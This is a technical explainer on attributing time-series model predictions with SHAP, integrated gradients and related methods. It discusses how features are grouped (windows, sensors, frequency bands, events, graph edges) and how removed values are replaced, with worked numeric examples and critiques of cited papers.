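f(x) = a² + b², where a = (1/50) Σ xₜ cos(2π · 8t/100) and b = (1/50) Σ xₜ sin(2π · 8t/100)

The output is 1 for an 8-cycle wave and 0 for a 5-cycle wave. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients and exact SHAP values both give each reading xₜ of the 8-cycle wave a score of xₜ²/50. A reading of 1 or −1 scores 0.02 and a reading of 0 scores 0, so the heat map has 16 bright patches, one for each peak and trough. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

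A second model ignores frequency and measures only the overall strength of the vibration:

g(x) = (1/50) Σ xₜ²

The second model also returns 1 for the 8-cycle wave, and its attribution is identical to the first model's in every cell. An engineer comparing the two maps could not tell that only one model depends on frequency. Both maps correctly divide the output among the time steps, but time steps are the wrong units for showing whether a model depends on frequency.

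In *What about the Latent Space?* (*Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction*, 2023), Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi tested integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME in ten experiments on artificial time series with a single variable. In four experiments, the class depended on whether the series contained a shapelet, a short distinctive shape that took up a fifth of the series. In the other six, it depended on the dominant wave's frequency, height or phase shift (the point in the cycle at which the wave starts). The researchers call such patterns "latent" because they lie in an underlying property of the series rather than in a particular stretch of time.

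In *What about the Latent Space?*, the six networks mostly learned the latent patterns well, with accuracy ranging from 91% to 97% for frequency and from 92% to 100% for height. Even so, the attribution methods did not produce interpretable maps when the pattern was latent. The study also covers maintenance data from real bearings with known latent patterns. An earlier workshop paper from the same project, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, calls the problem a "systematic failure".

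These maps failed to be useful, but they may still be faithful to their models, as the maps for f and g show. Some of the bad maps may also have come from bad models. Two of the recurrent networks classified phase shifts with only 52% and 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing, so there was little for an attribution to show.

Schröder and colleagues suggest looking at maps from several methods first. If the maps highlight one short segment, the model probably relies on a shapelet. If they make no sense, a counterfactual (a similar series that the model puts in the other class) may help. In their examples, plotting the two series together made differences in height and phase visible. A user who already knows which property matters can also calculate it beforehand and train a new model on it. The property then gets its own score, but that score explains the new model rather than the one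 already in use.

### Cells, time steps and windows

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) compares several ways of defining a feature for SHAP, using heart recordings from PTB-XL, a public collection. Each recording lasts 10 seconds and has 12 leads, or measuring channels, with 1,000 readings per lead, so the number of features can vary widely depending on the definition.

| One feature is | Number of features | What the scores can show | What they hide |
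|---|---|---|---|
| A cell | 12,000 | Which lead mattered at which moment | Patterns that span several readings |
| A time step, with all leads | 1,000 | When something mattered | Which lead mattered |
| A lead, for the whole recording | 12 | Which lead mattered | When it mattered |
| A fixed window of 100 steps, with all leads | 10 | Roughly when something mattered | Which lead mattered, and patterns that cross a boundary |
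| A group of leads over a segment | About 32 | Which related leads mattered during which stretch | Differences within the group and the segment |
| A frequency band | As many as the user defines | Which rhythms mattered | When they mattered |

An exact SHAP calculation takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks with 10 windows and 4,096 with 12 leads. With 1,000 time steps or 12,000 cells, the user can only estimate the scores. Grouping time steps into fixed windows, as WindowSHAP does, is therefore an easy way to make the calculation practical. It also keeps neighboring readings together, so an altered series has far fewer jumps.

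However, windows can cut a pattern in two. Suppose an abnormal heartbeat runs from step 96 to step 105, two 100-step windows meet after step 100, and the model reacts only to the complete shape. If the heartbeat adds 1 to the output, each window gets a SHAP value of 0.5. Spreading these values evenly within the windows gives each of the 200 steps 0.005, although the abnormal heartbeat lasted only 10 steps.

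Narrower windows locate a pattern more precisely, but each contains less of it, and there are more scores to estimate. Mekonnen warns in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers Through Post-Hoc XAI Methods Capturing Temporal Dependencies* that different widths can give different explanations of the same prediction. One easy check is to shift all the boundaries by half a window and recompute the scores. If one high-scoring window becomes two lower-scoring ones, the original boundaries happened to fit the pattern, while the reverse means they cut through it.

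Windows can differ in length. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of cutting a series into segments, including equal lengths. It also divides each segment's score by the segment's length, so that the scores of its time steps add up to the segment's score. A score of 6 becomes 0.6 per step in a segment of 10 steps and 0.06 in a segment of 100. Copying the 6 to every step would instead give totals of 60 and 600. Dividing by length is correct, but it makes long segments look pale on a heat map even when their total contribution is large, so the totals are worth reporting too.

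### Why adding up cell scores does not score the group

If you compute a SHAP value for every cell and add up the values for each sensor, the sum can differ from the score the sensor would get as a single feature. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) lists five industrial monitoring systems that use this shortcut.

An alarm might multiply a patient's temperature at 1 p.m., temperature at 2 p.m. and heart rate to get a score of 18. With a baseline of zeros, the score is 0 unless all three readings are present.

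| What counts as a feature | Temperature | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading, then adding up | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 |
| Each variable | 9 | 9 |

The heart rate's score rises from 6 to 9, although neither the model nor the patient has changed. As in the two-reading alarm, whichever feature SHAP adds last gets the full 18. The heart rate comes last in a third of the orders with three features and in half with two. If the alarm multiplied 24 hourly temperatures and one heart rate to reach 18, the heart rate would get 18/25 = 0.72 and the temperatures 17.28 in total. A variable can therefore gain credit just because a device records it more often.

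The two calculations always agree if the model's output is a sum of effects that each involve at most two readings. They can differ when three or more readings interact, as they easily do in a neural network. Integrated gradients doesn't have this problem because it moves all the readings along the same line, so their scores add up to the group's score.

Franco de la Peña and colleagues form the groups before calculating Shapley values. They tested their method, ShaTS, on a recurrent network that detects attacks on a small water treatment plant. The plant had 44 active sensors and actuators. The network received them as 69 columns, because devices with distinct states, such as valves, need several on/off columns. Each window covered 10 time steps, for a total of 690 cells. ShaTS offers three ways to group them:

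- by time step, which gives 10 features and shows when an attack affected the prediction
- by sensor or actuator, which gives 44 features and shows which device to inspect
- by process, such as filtration or chemical dosing, which gives 6 features and shows which part of the plant to inspect.

An exact calculation for six processes needs only 2⁶ = 64 coalitions. With the experiment's background sample of 500 windows, one explanation would take up to 32,000 runs of the network. A longer window would not change the number of sensors or processes.

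Grouping also affects how realistic the altered inputs are. If ShaTS replaces a whole sensor, it takes all 10 steps from one background window, so the sensor's trace has no artificial jumps. But the new readings may contradict those kept from other sensors, for example by showing water flowing through a closed valve. If ShaTS replaces whole time steps, the readings within each step fit together, but a sensor's trace can jump from one step to the next.

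### Groups of variables over segments

GroupSegment-SHAP derives its groups from the data, so it doesn't need someone who knows which sensors belong together, as ShaTS does. It first measures how strongly the variables in each pair depend on each other in the training data, using a statistic that also detects nonlinear relationships, and clusters the variables accordingly. For each cluster, it then looks for times when the distribution of the readings changes. It cuts the series there if the change is larger than random reshuffling would normally produce, then searches both parts for further cuts. Each segment of each cluster becomes one feature.

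On the heart recordings, this reduced 12,000 cells to an average of 31.8 features. The clusters made some medical sense because they paired leads from neighboring positions on the chest. Kim and Park compared the method with five others in two tests. The first, a deletion test, replaces the highest-scoring cells with average values and measures how much the model's error grows. The second uses artificial data with a planted signal and measures overlap, which is the number of cells that are both highlighted and part of the signal, divided by the number that are either.

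| Method | One feature is | Deletion test, heart recordings | Overlap with planted signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | A cell | 0.066 | 0.080 |
| TimeSHAP | A time step | 0.098 | 0.081 |
| WindowSHAP | A fixed window | 0.087 | 0.085 |
| TSHAP | A sliding window | 0.087 | 0.085 |
| SequenceSHAP | A subsequence | 0.132 | 0.324 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | A group over a segment | 0.171 | 0.403 |

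GroupSegment-SHAP also came first in the deletion test on the other three datasets. The planted signals were groups of variables over segments, which Kim and Park acknowledge may favor their method. All methods were also given the same number of model calls, so Kernel SHAP had to estimate 12,000 scores with a number of calls suited to 32. Its poor result shows that cells are a bad choice when model calls are limited, but not that accurate cell scores would be unfaithful.

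In a further experiment, on data from an electrical transformer, grouping the variables mattered more than choosing where to cut the series. The full method scored 25.86 in the deletion test, where higher is better. Replacing its segments with the same number of equal windows lowered the score to 23.25, while treating each variable separately lowered it to 18.15. Without groups, equal windows scored 20.79, which was better than the data-driven segments. The choice of groups also matters, because in a separate comparison on the same data, random groups scored 16.2 and no groups scored 22.1.

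The method groups variables that depend on each other in the data, but the model may not use them together. For stock market data, it put the 10-day and 20-day moving averages of the price in one group. This group could get the same score whether the model used both averages or only the 10-day one. To find out which variables matter, the user can split the highest-scoring group and recalculate the scores with only a few more features.

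### Frequency bands

None of these groupings would distinguish the two vibration models, because they all divide the series by time or by variable. The features have to be frequencies instead, but the model takes a series of readings as input.

Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, solve this by putting a conversion step in front of the model. If F turns a series x into its frequencies z, and F⁻¹ turns them back, the new model is

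M′(z) = M(F⁻¹(z))

M′ takes frequencies as input, converts them into a series and runs the original model M on that series. It gives the same outputs as M, so it needs no retraining, and standard attribution methods can score its inputs. A series of 100 readings has 51 frequencies, from 0 to 50 cycles, which the user can combine into a few bands.

Suppose the input to the two vibration models is the sum of an 8-cycle wave and a 3-cycle wave, each with a height of 1. The frequency model f gives the 8-cycle wave a score of 1 and the 3-cycle wave a score of 0. The strength model g gives each wave a score of 1. These scores show that only f depends on a particular frequency.

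However, frequency scores can't show when something happened, because removing one frequency changes every reading in the series. They also work poorly for brief events. A spike that lasts a single time step contains all 51 frequencies, from 0 to 50 cycles, so the scores for a spike detector would be spread thinly over all of them. One compromise is to make each feature a frequency band within a short stretch of time. For recordings of spoken digits, Rezaei and Liu found that this concentrated the scores on the part of the recording that contained speech.

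They also propose using the changes between consecutive readings as features. The series 10, 12, 15, 15 becomes 10, 2, 3, 0. Setting the 2 to zero and converting back to readings gives 10, 10, 13, 13, so its score measures the effect of the first rise on everything that follows. This suits series with a trend, where the level keeps changing but a particular rise or fall matters. In an artificial example with large, slow swings, occlusion found a small pattern when the features were changes but not when they were readings.

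Rezaei and Liu judge explanations partly by their sparsity, meaning how few features have large scores, and suggest using such a measure to choose the representation automatically. Sparse explanations are easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. It is safer to choose a representation using knowledge of the subject, such as frequencies for a vibrating machine, and then check that removing the top features changes the output.

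Software for this kind of analysis exists. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) adapted SHAP to stretches of time, frequencies and summary statistics of a series. *Timeseries Saliency Maps*, from the EPFL Center for Digital Trust, describes a library that scores time steps, frequencies or independent components, which are separate source signals it reconstructs from several measured channels.

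### Event records

An event record lists things that happened at irregular times, such as the logins and payments on a bank account. A single event is often meaningful, so it makes a natural feature, but records can be very long and vary greatly in length.

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) pools old events into a single feature. It first splits the record into the latest event and everything before it, then calculates exact SHAP values for the two parts, which takes only four masks. It moves the split back one event at a time until the absolute value of the older part's score is below 0.025. It then treats that part as one feature and gives each later event its own score.

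The TimeSHAP paper reports a test on 1,000 records that a recurrent network for detecting account takeovers had flagged as fraud. Pooling reduced the median number of features from 138.5 to 14. With a limit of 32,000 masks, TimeSHAP could calculate exact scores for 58% of the records, up from 10% without pooling. The standard deviation of the scores between runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times the mean, which is still large enough to make repeated runs advisable.

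In one record with 286 events, the network gave a fraud score of 0.84, and TimeSHAP treated the oldest 277 events as one feature. A change to the account settings four events before the latest payment contributed most, 0.48. The payment just before the latest one contributed 0.24, and the latest payment only 0.001. The settings change was followed by a login and then payments, a well-known pattern in stolen accounts. An explanation that covered only the latest payment would have left out the settings change.

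Pooling can hide old events that matter. If one old event adds 0.3 to the model's score and another subtracts 0.3, their combined attribution is about zero, and TimeSHAP may pool both as unimportant. Splitting the pooled history into several blocks and scoring each one takes little computation and can reveal events that cancel out.

TimeSHAP can also treat each variable as one feature across the whole record. Attributions computed this way showed that the customer's age had a large influence on the fraud scores, and a later audit found a difference in false alarms that disadvantaged older customers. TimeSHAP scores a single cell (one variable at one event) only if both the event and the variable are important, and pools the remaining cells. In another record with more than 2,000 cells, it attributed 0.21 of a fraud score of 0.57 to one cell, an unusually large payment amount.

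However events are grouped, the user has to decide how to remove one. Suppose a customer logs in at 9:00 and again at 9:02, then makes a payment at 9:03, and one of the model's inputs is the time since the previous event. Deleting the second login lengthens the gap before the payment from one minute to three. The login's score then includes the effect of the longer gap, which may be large if the model treats quick payments as suspicious. Leaving the gap at one minute avoids this, but the gap then doesn't match the timestamps of the remaining events.

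The alternative is to blank the event, keeping its place in the record but replacing its contents. TimeSHAP does this with average values from the training data. The gaps between the other events stay the same, but the blank may be unlike any real event. About 70% of the events in the bank's data were logins, 20% payments and 10% changes to the account. If a model receives the type of event as three on/off columns, the average event has values of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in them, which the model has never seen. The next section discusses better replacements.

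A blanked event also still takes up a place in the record, so a model that counts events will count it. Blanking is therefore reasonable for measuring what an event's contents contributed, while deletion is better for measuring the effect of the event having happened at all. Deletion requires a model that accepts shorter records, and the user has to recalculate the gaps between events. Doing both for the few highest-scoring events shows whether the choice matters.

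### Graphs

In a graph, such as a network of bank accounts connected by payments, features can be nodes, edges or larger subgraphs. For 50 accounts and 200 payments, scoring nodes gives 50 features and scoring edges gives 200. Node scores show which accounts mattered, but edge scores are needed to show which of their payments did. Edge scores alone don't show whether the model also used data about the accounts, such as their age. Treating a subgraph as one feature can reveal a ring of accounts that pass money around, but it hides which payments in the ring were essential. Someone has to choose the subgraphs, because there are far too many to score them all.

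GNNExplainer, a widely used method for graph neural networks, searches for a small subgraph that preserves as much information about the prediction as possible. Dao (2023) explains in *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* that GNNExplainer returns one mask for edges and another for node features. The scores in these masks are unsigned, so Dao combined GNNExplainer with Shapley values, which are signed, for both edges and node features.

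Removing part of a graph also affects the parts around it, because graph neural networks update each node by combining information from its neighbors, often by averaging. Suppose an account has four neighbors with risk levels of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for an average of 0.3. Removing the risky neighbor lowers the average to 0.1. Removing one of the safe neighbors raises it to about 0.37, because the risky one now makes up a third of the neighborhood instead of a quarter. The safe neighbor's negative score is faithful, but it depends as much on how the neighbor dilutes the others as on the neighbor's own data.

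Integrated gradients raises a different problem if the features are edges. Its path increases each edge's weight from 0 to 1, so it passes through graphs that the model never saw in training, such as one in which 40% of a payment exists. The start of the path can also be wrong. If the software sets the weight of the risky neighbor's edge to 0 but still divides by four, the average is 0.075, whereas deleting the edge gives 0.1. To check for this, the user can run the model once with the edge's weight at 0 and once with the edge deleted. The outputs should be the same.

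Removing a node also removes all its edges, which may cut off other nodes. If account B is the only connection between accounts A and C, removing B also removes any influence C had on the prediction for A. Removing only the edge between B and C shows how much of the change in the prediction came from losing C.

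## Choosing what replaces a removed value

After deciding what counts as a feature, users of occlusion, LIME or SHAP must choose what replaces a feature when the method removes it. This choice can change the scores, as can the choice of baseline in integrated gradients.

### What common replacements do to a series

Suppose one patient has a steadily rising fever, with hourly readings of 38.0, 38.4, 38.8, 39.2 and 39.6 °C. Another has a brief spike, with readings of 37, 37, 40, 37 and 37 °C. The table shows what several rules would replace the third reading with.

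| Replacement | Rising fever (38.8) | Spike (40) | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | It is an impossible temperature, unless scaling has made zero the average |
| Average over all patients | 36.9 | 36.9 | It creates a dip in the series of anyone with a fever |
| Average of the patient's own readings | 38.8 | 37.6 | It hides a constant fever |
| Straight line between the neighbors | 38.8 | 37 | It hides whatever lies on a trend |
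| Moving average of three readings | 38.8 | 38 | It hides trends and keeps part of a spike |
| Another patient's reading | 37.2, for example | 37.2 | It creates a step on each side |
| Prediction by a learned generator | About 38.8 | About 37 | It restores what the neighbors reveal |

Three of these rules leave the rising fever unchanged, so the third reading gets an occlusion score of zero for any model, even one that uses only that reading.

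Replacement rules that create a jump can cause the opposite error. Suppose an alarm returns the largest change between consecutive readings, which is 0.4 for the rising fever. Replacing the third reading with the average over all patients changes the series to 38.0, 38.4, 36.9, 39.2 and 39.6, and the largest change becomes 2.3. The third reading gets an occlusion score of 0.4 − 2.3 = −1.9, as if it had lowered the alarm's output, but the difference comes entirely from the artificial dip.

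*ARTA* (2026), a method for making anomaly detectors more robust, tries to prevent artificial jumps by replacing masked time steps with each sensor's average within the series. This keeps the values in a normal range for that sensor, but a jump remains wherever the real readings were far from their average.

*CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) finds segments that resemble learned short patterns and calculates their Shapley values. It fills removed segments by linear interpolation, which joins the readings on either side with a straight line. The method did well on artificial data with planted signals, but the main ablation tests varied other parts of it, so they don't show how much the interpolation helped. Interpolation also needs a reading on both sides, which a segment at the end of a series lacks. A perfectly straight stretch is unusual in a noisy signal, so a model that detects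 stuck sensors might react to it.

Averages are especially misleading for oscillating signals. If recordings of a vibrating machine start at random points in the cycle, their average is close to a flat line, which looks like a recording of a stopped machine.

A replacement can therefore act as evidence for one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls this "missingness bias". In its medical imaging example, hiding regions outside a tumor pushed predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumor was still visible. ROCKET's confident predictions for an all-zero series, described earlier, are a similar problem. To measure the bias, the user can remove features at random from many inputs and compare how often the model predicts each class before and after. If a fault detector flags 10% of the intact series but 60% of the altered ones, the replacement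 is biasing it towards predicting faults.

### When zero means "not measured"

Doctors order many tests only occasionally, so a grid of hourly hospital data has many empty cells. Software often fills them with zeros and may add an on/off column that shows whether a measurement was taken. Setting a cell to zero to remove its value can therefore make it look as if nobody ordered the test.

Suppose a sepsis model returns a risk of 0.60 for a patient with a high blood lactate of 4. It would return 0.25 if the lactate were a normal 1, and 0.10 if lactate had not been tested.

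- Replacing the 4 with a 1 gives lactate a score of 0.35, which measures the effect of the result.
- Removing the test altogether gives a score of 0.50. The extra 0.15 is the effect of a doctor having ordered it.
- Setting the value to zero but leaving the on/off column at "measured" describes a patient with no lactate in their blood, which is impossible.

The order can have a large effect, since the timing of a test often predicts survival better than its result. Standardizing the data doesn't remove the ambiguity, because zero then stands for the average value. Without an on/off column, the model can't distinguish an average result from a missing one.

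Some systems instead carry the last measurement forward until there is a new one. If the 2 p.m. lactate value also fills the cells for 3, 4 and 5 p.m., replacing only the 2 p.m. cell leaves three copies in place. The user should change the original measurement and rerun the step that fills the gaps.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) uses records that list each measurement as an event instead of placing it on a grid. Some of its masks keep the event but replace its value with one drawn at random or taken from a near neighbor. For other methods, it deletes the event. As with the bank events in the previous section, replacing the value of a lactate test scores only the result, while deleting the event also scores the fact that the test was ordered.

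### A dilemma in numbers

Drawing replacements from other patients also requires deciding whether they should fit the readings that the method keeps. Marginal replacement ignores the kept readings, while conditional replacement draws values that are plausible given them.

Let X₁ and X₂ be a patient's temperatures at 1 p.m. and 2 p.m., measured in degrees above the average. They are related by

X₂ = 0.9 · X₁ + noise

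where the noise averages zero. The patient's readings are (2, 1.8), and the model uses only the second one:

f₁(x₁, x₂) = x₂

The average output is 0 and the output for this patient is 1.8, so SHAP has to divide 1.8 between the two readings.

With marginal replacement, keeping only x₁ gives an average output of 0, because the 2 p.m. reading comes from random patients. Keeping only x₂ gives 1.8, so the scores are 0 for x₁ and 1.8 for x₂. With conditional replacement, keeping only x₁ = 2 gives an average output of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because patients with that reading at 1 p.m. average 1.8 an hour later. Either reading alone now gives 1.8, so each gets a score of 0.9, even though the model never uses x₁.

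This seems to settle the matter in favor of marginal replacement, but now suppose there is no noise, so X₂ is always exactly 0.9 · X₁. A second model is

f₃(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + (x₂ − 0.9 · x₁)

The part in brackets is zero for every real patient, so f₃ gives the same output as f₁ on real data. The table shows the average output for each set of kept readings.

| Readings kept | f₁, marginal | f₁, conditional | f₃, marginal | f₃, conditional |
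|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁ | 0 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Only x₂ | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Both | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| **SHAP values of x₁ and x₂** | **0 and 1.8** | **0.9 and 0.9** | **−1.8 and 3.6** | **0.9 and 0.9** |

Marginal replacement gives the two models very different explanations. The difference comes from inputs that never occur in this data, such as (2, 0), a fever that vanishes within an hour. Conditional replacement gives both models the same explanation, but it still credits x₁ under f₁.

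Conditional replacement has a stronger effect on longer series. If a patient's 24 hourly readings are always identical and the model uses only the last one, each reading gets 1/24 of the credit, or 0.075 out of 1.8. The heat map is even, so it doesn't show which hour the model uses.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend marginal replacement in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a patient's real temperature from the number entered into the program. A real fever at 1 p.m. makes a fever at 2 p.m. more likely, but overwriting one number in the program doesn't change the others. To measure an input's effect on the output, they therefore recommend setting that input to its value and drawing the remaining inputs without regard to it. The drawn inputs can still fit one another because they all come from one patient.

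Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement and used marginal replacement as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation the right definition and warn against trying to "improve" SHAP by making it more conditional. Sundararajan and Najmi likewise object to giving credit to features that the model ignores.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional replacement in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They argue that training does not determine how a neural network responds to impossible inputs. They tested this with an artificial outlier detector. Each data point had 20 features that normally agreed with one another, but in outliers the first five contradicted the rest. The detector identified every outlier. With marginal replacement, however, the first five features failed to get the five highest scores in a quarter of the explanations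 when there was little noise, and in two thirds when there was more. Marginal replacement had created new outliers by mixing features from different data points, and the detector was reacting to these. The error rate was much lower with conditional replacement.

In another experiment, they trained a network to predict income from census data and then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, but its marginal score for sex fell to zero while its conditional score stayed similar. The zero may correctly describe the network's use of the column labeled "sex", but reading it as evidence that the network treats men and women equally would be a serious mistake, because the network can get the same information from other columns.

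Frye and colleagues also tested what conditional scores measure. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 combinations of ten features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten features. This is good evidence that, for an accurate model, conditional scores show which features predict the outcome, and these may differ from the features the model uses.

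Chen and colleagues named the two positions "true to the model" and "true to the data", and argued that the choice depends on the purpose. Their loan experiment, described earlier, favored marginal replacement, and their gene experiment favored conditional replacement. They also found that changing the model, rather than the replacement method, can help. When they used a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal scores spread the credit too. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also advises choosing according to purpose, while *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional replacement.

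Marginal replacement is the better starting point for debugging a sequence model, because it gives a score of zero to any reading the model doesn't use. It is also much easier to compute, since conditional replacement requires a good model of the data, as Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey. Choosing features that depend less on one another, such as long segments instead of single readings, reduces the number of off-data inputs. If X₂ were 0.2 · X₁ plus noise, the conditional scores for f₁ would be 0.2 and 1.6, close to the marginal scores of 0 and 1.8. The two methods agree when the features are fully independent.

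### The DAG-faithfulness preprint

A preprint from July 2026, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, asks for an attribution that avoids both problems. It describes a forecasting model by a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which arrows run from input readings to forecasts. There is an arrow if the reading and the forecast still depend on each other when all other readings and forecasts are known. An explanation is "DAG-faithful" if it implies the same pattern of dependence. This leads to two conditions:

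- On-manifold evaluation: models that agree on all inputs that can occur must get the same attributions.
- Conditional separation: a reading must get a score of zero if it is independent of the output given the other readings.

In the temperature example, marginal replacement violates the on-manifold evaluation condition because it gives f₃ and f₁ different attributions. Conditional replacement violates the conditional separation condition because it gives x₁ a nonzero attribution under f₁.

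The preprint tests methods on general versions of f₁ and f₃ and on a third model, f₂, which adds a multiple of x₁ to f₁ and so really uses both readings. The data for f₁ and f₂ contain noise, while the dependence is exact for f₃. The table shows the average size of the score for x₁.

| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be above 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
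| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE, a version of LIME | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient and SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients and a temporal version | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The results for f₃ confirm that many common methods depend on how a model behaves away from real data. The preprint's theory is less convincing. One theorem states that SHAP fails on f₁ with either marginal or conditional replacement. The proof works for conditional replacement, but marginal replacement can't give x₁ a nonzero score if changing x₁ never affects the output. The preprint's own table shows 0.00 for Kernel SHAP on f₁.

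The error seems to come from the term "marginal influence". The preprint defines it as the average output among cases with the observed value of X₁, minus the overall average. This is a conditional average, and in the temperature example it is 1.8. The appendix concludes that, for certain weights, SHAP and LIME can't distinguish f₁ from f₂, but this doesn't follow for marginal SHAP, which gives x₁ a score of zero under f₁ and a non-zero score under f₂.

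The definition of an arrow also has a problem when the dependence is exact. Once X₂ is known, X₁ has only one possible value, so the definition removes the arrow from X₁ to the forecast. But X₂ also has only one possible value once X₁ is known, so the arrow from X₂ should disappear too, yet the preprint keeps it in its diagrams. Under the definition, f₁ would have no arrows, although it calculates its forecast from x₂. Both readings would then need a score of zero, which is incompatible with completeness because the output of 1.8 differs from the average of 0.

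Something similar happens when a model makes several forecasts, even if the data are noisy. Suppose it predicts x₂ for 3 p.m. and 0.9 · x₂ for 4 p.m. Each forecast determines the other, so conditioning on the other forecast removes every arrow from the inputs to the forecasts.

The condition of on-manifold evaluation is also weaker than it looks, because it excludes only impossible inputs and allows very unlikely ones. With normally distributed noise, every pair of temperatures is possible, so marginal SHAP meets both conditions even if most of its altered inputs will never occur in any hospital. The condition does exclude inputs that break an exact dependence, which occurs in practice between, for example, a moving average and the readings it summarizes.

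### FIT, WinIT and Dynamask

These three methods try to remove readings without creating unrealistic series. FIT, which *What went wrong and when?* (2020) introduced, trains a generator to predict each time step from the earlier ones. It then scores new readings by how much they shift the model's predicted probabilities:

score = KL(full prediction, prediction before the new readings) − KL(full prediction, prediction with only some of the new readings)

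KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. For the second term, FIT keeps the readings it is scoring, draws the others from the generator and averages the model's predictions.

Suppose the predicted risk of sepsis was 0.2 an hour ago and is 0.7 after the latest readings. If FIT keeps only the new temperature and generates the other new readings, the average predicted risk is 0.6. The KL divergence between the current prediction and the earlier one is 0.583, and between the current prediction and the temperature-only one it is 0.022. Temperature's score is the difference, 0.561, which is almost the whole shift.

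FIT is better at explaining why a prediction changed than why it is high or low. If a patient's temperature has been 39.5 °C for ten hours and the predicted risk has stayed at 0.7, the latest reading doesn't shift the prediction, so FIT gives it a score of about zero, even if a normal reading would have lowered the risk considerably. FIT also scores a reading only by its effect on the prediction made when it arrives. WinIT includes the effect on later predictions within a window, so it can detect delayed effects.

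Dynamask replaces masked cells with a blurred version of the series, such as a moving average, instead of values from a generator. It learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each cell, adjusting it to change the prediction as little as possible while keeping few cells. As in the fever example, a moving average leaves a steady trend unchanged, so Dynamask can mask readings on the trend without changing the prediction, even if the model relies on them.

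In the July preprint, FIT, WinIT and Dynamask all correctly gave x₁ a score of zero under f₁ and f₃. Under f₂, which does use x₁, FIT and WinIT also gave it zero, and Dynamask gave it only 0.01. A method that gave every reading zero would pass two of the three tests, and the tables don't include scores for x₂, which could rule out that these methods do so. The preprint counts Dynamask's 0.01 as a success and TS-MULE's 0.01 under f₁ as a failure, so a tiny numerical error could reverse either result.

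Realistic replacements can cause such misses because the better the generator predicts a removed reading, the less that reading seems to matter. Suppose f₂ = x₂ + 0.5 · x₁, so the output for (2, 1.8) is 2.8. If there is almost no noise, a good generator uses x₂ = 1.8 to restore x₁ to about 2. The output stays at about 2.8, so x₁ appears irrelevant. Replacing x₁ with its average of 0 would lower the output to 1.8.

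This probably doesn't fully explain the zeros in the preprint, though. The scores in its tables imply that X₁ varied about as much as the noise, so X₂ could not have restored it precisely. Another possible cause is a mismatch between the methods and the test. FIT compares probabilities at successive time steps, while f₂ returns a single number after both readings. The preprint still describes these methods as the most promising starting point and recommends conditioning on all remaining inputs, but it doesn't present a method that meets both of its conditions.

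In *Advancing Explainability in Multivariate Time Series Classification through Generative Models*, Meng (2024) trains a generator to fill in randomly hidden stretches of a series. A second network tries to distinguish the results from real series, which pushes the generator towards realistic output. Meng treats a classifier's accuracy on altered series as a sign of how realistic they are. But accuracy also stays high if the generator restores the information that the method was supposed to remove.

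### Measuring how unrealistic the altered inputs are

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, compared four kinds of replacement. Their method, TimeX++, learns which cells to keep and uses a generator to turn the masked series into a realistic one. They measured how far the altered series were from real data in three ways. The first estimates how probable each altered series is under a smooth density fitted to the real ones. The second is the KL divergence between altered and real data. The third, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the two sets of series as a whole. These are the results for SeqComb-UV, an artificial dataset with one variable and 200 time steps.

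| Replacement | Log density (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | MMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −90.1 | 0.399 | 0.167 |
| Average | −83.0 | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| Random values from the data | −100.1 | 0.498 | 0.009 |
| TimeX++ generator | −57.9 | 0.060 | 0.078 |

Random values are the worst choice by density and KL divergence but the best by MMD, probably because each altered series is an implausible mixture, while the set as a whole has about the right range of values. A user who reported only one of these measures could therefore defend almost any choice. On the other three artificial datasets, the generator did best by all three measures. But its training includes a penalty based on KL divergence, so it has an advantage on that measure.

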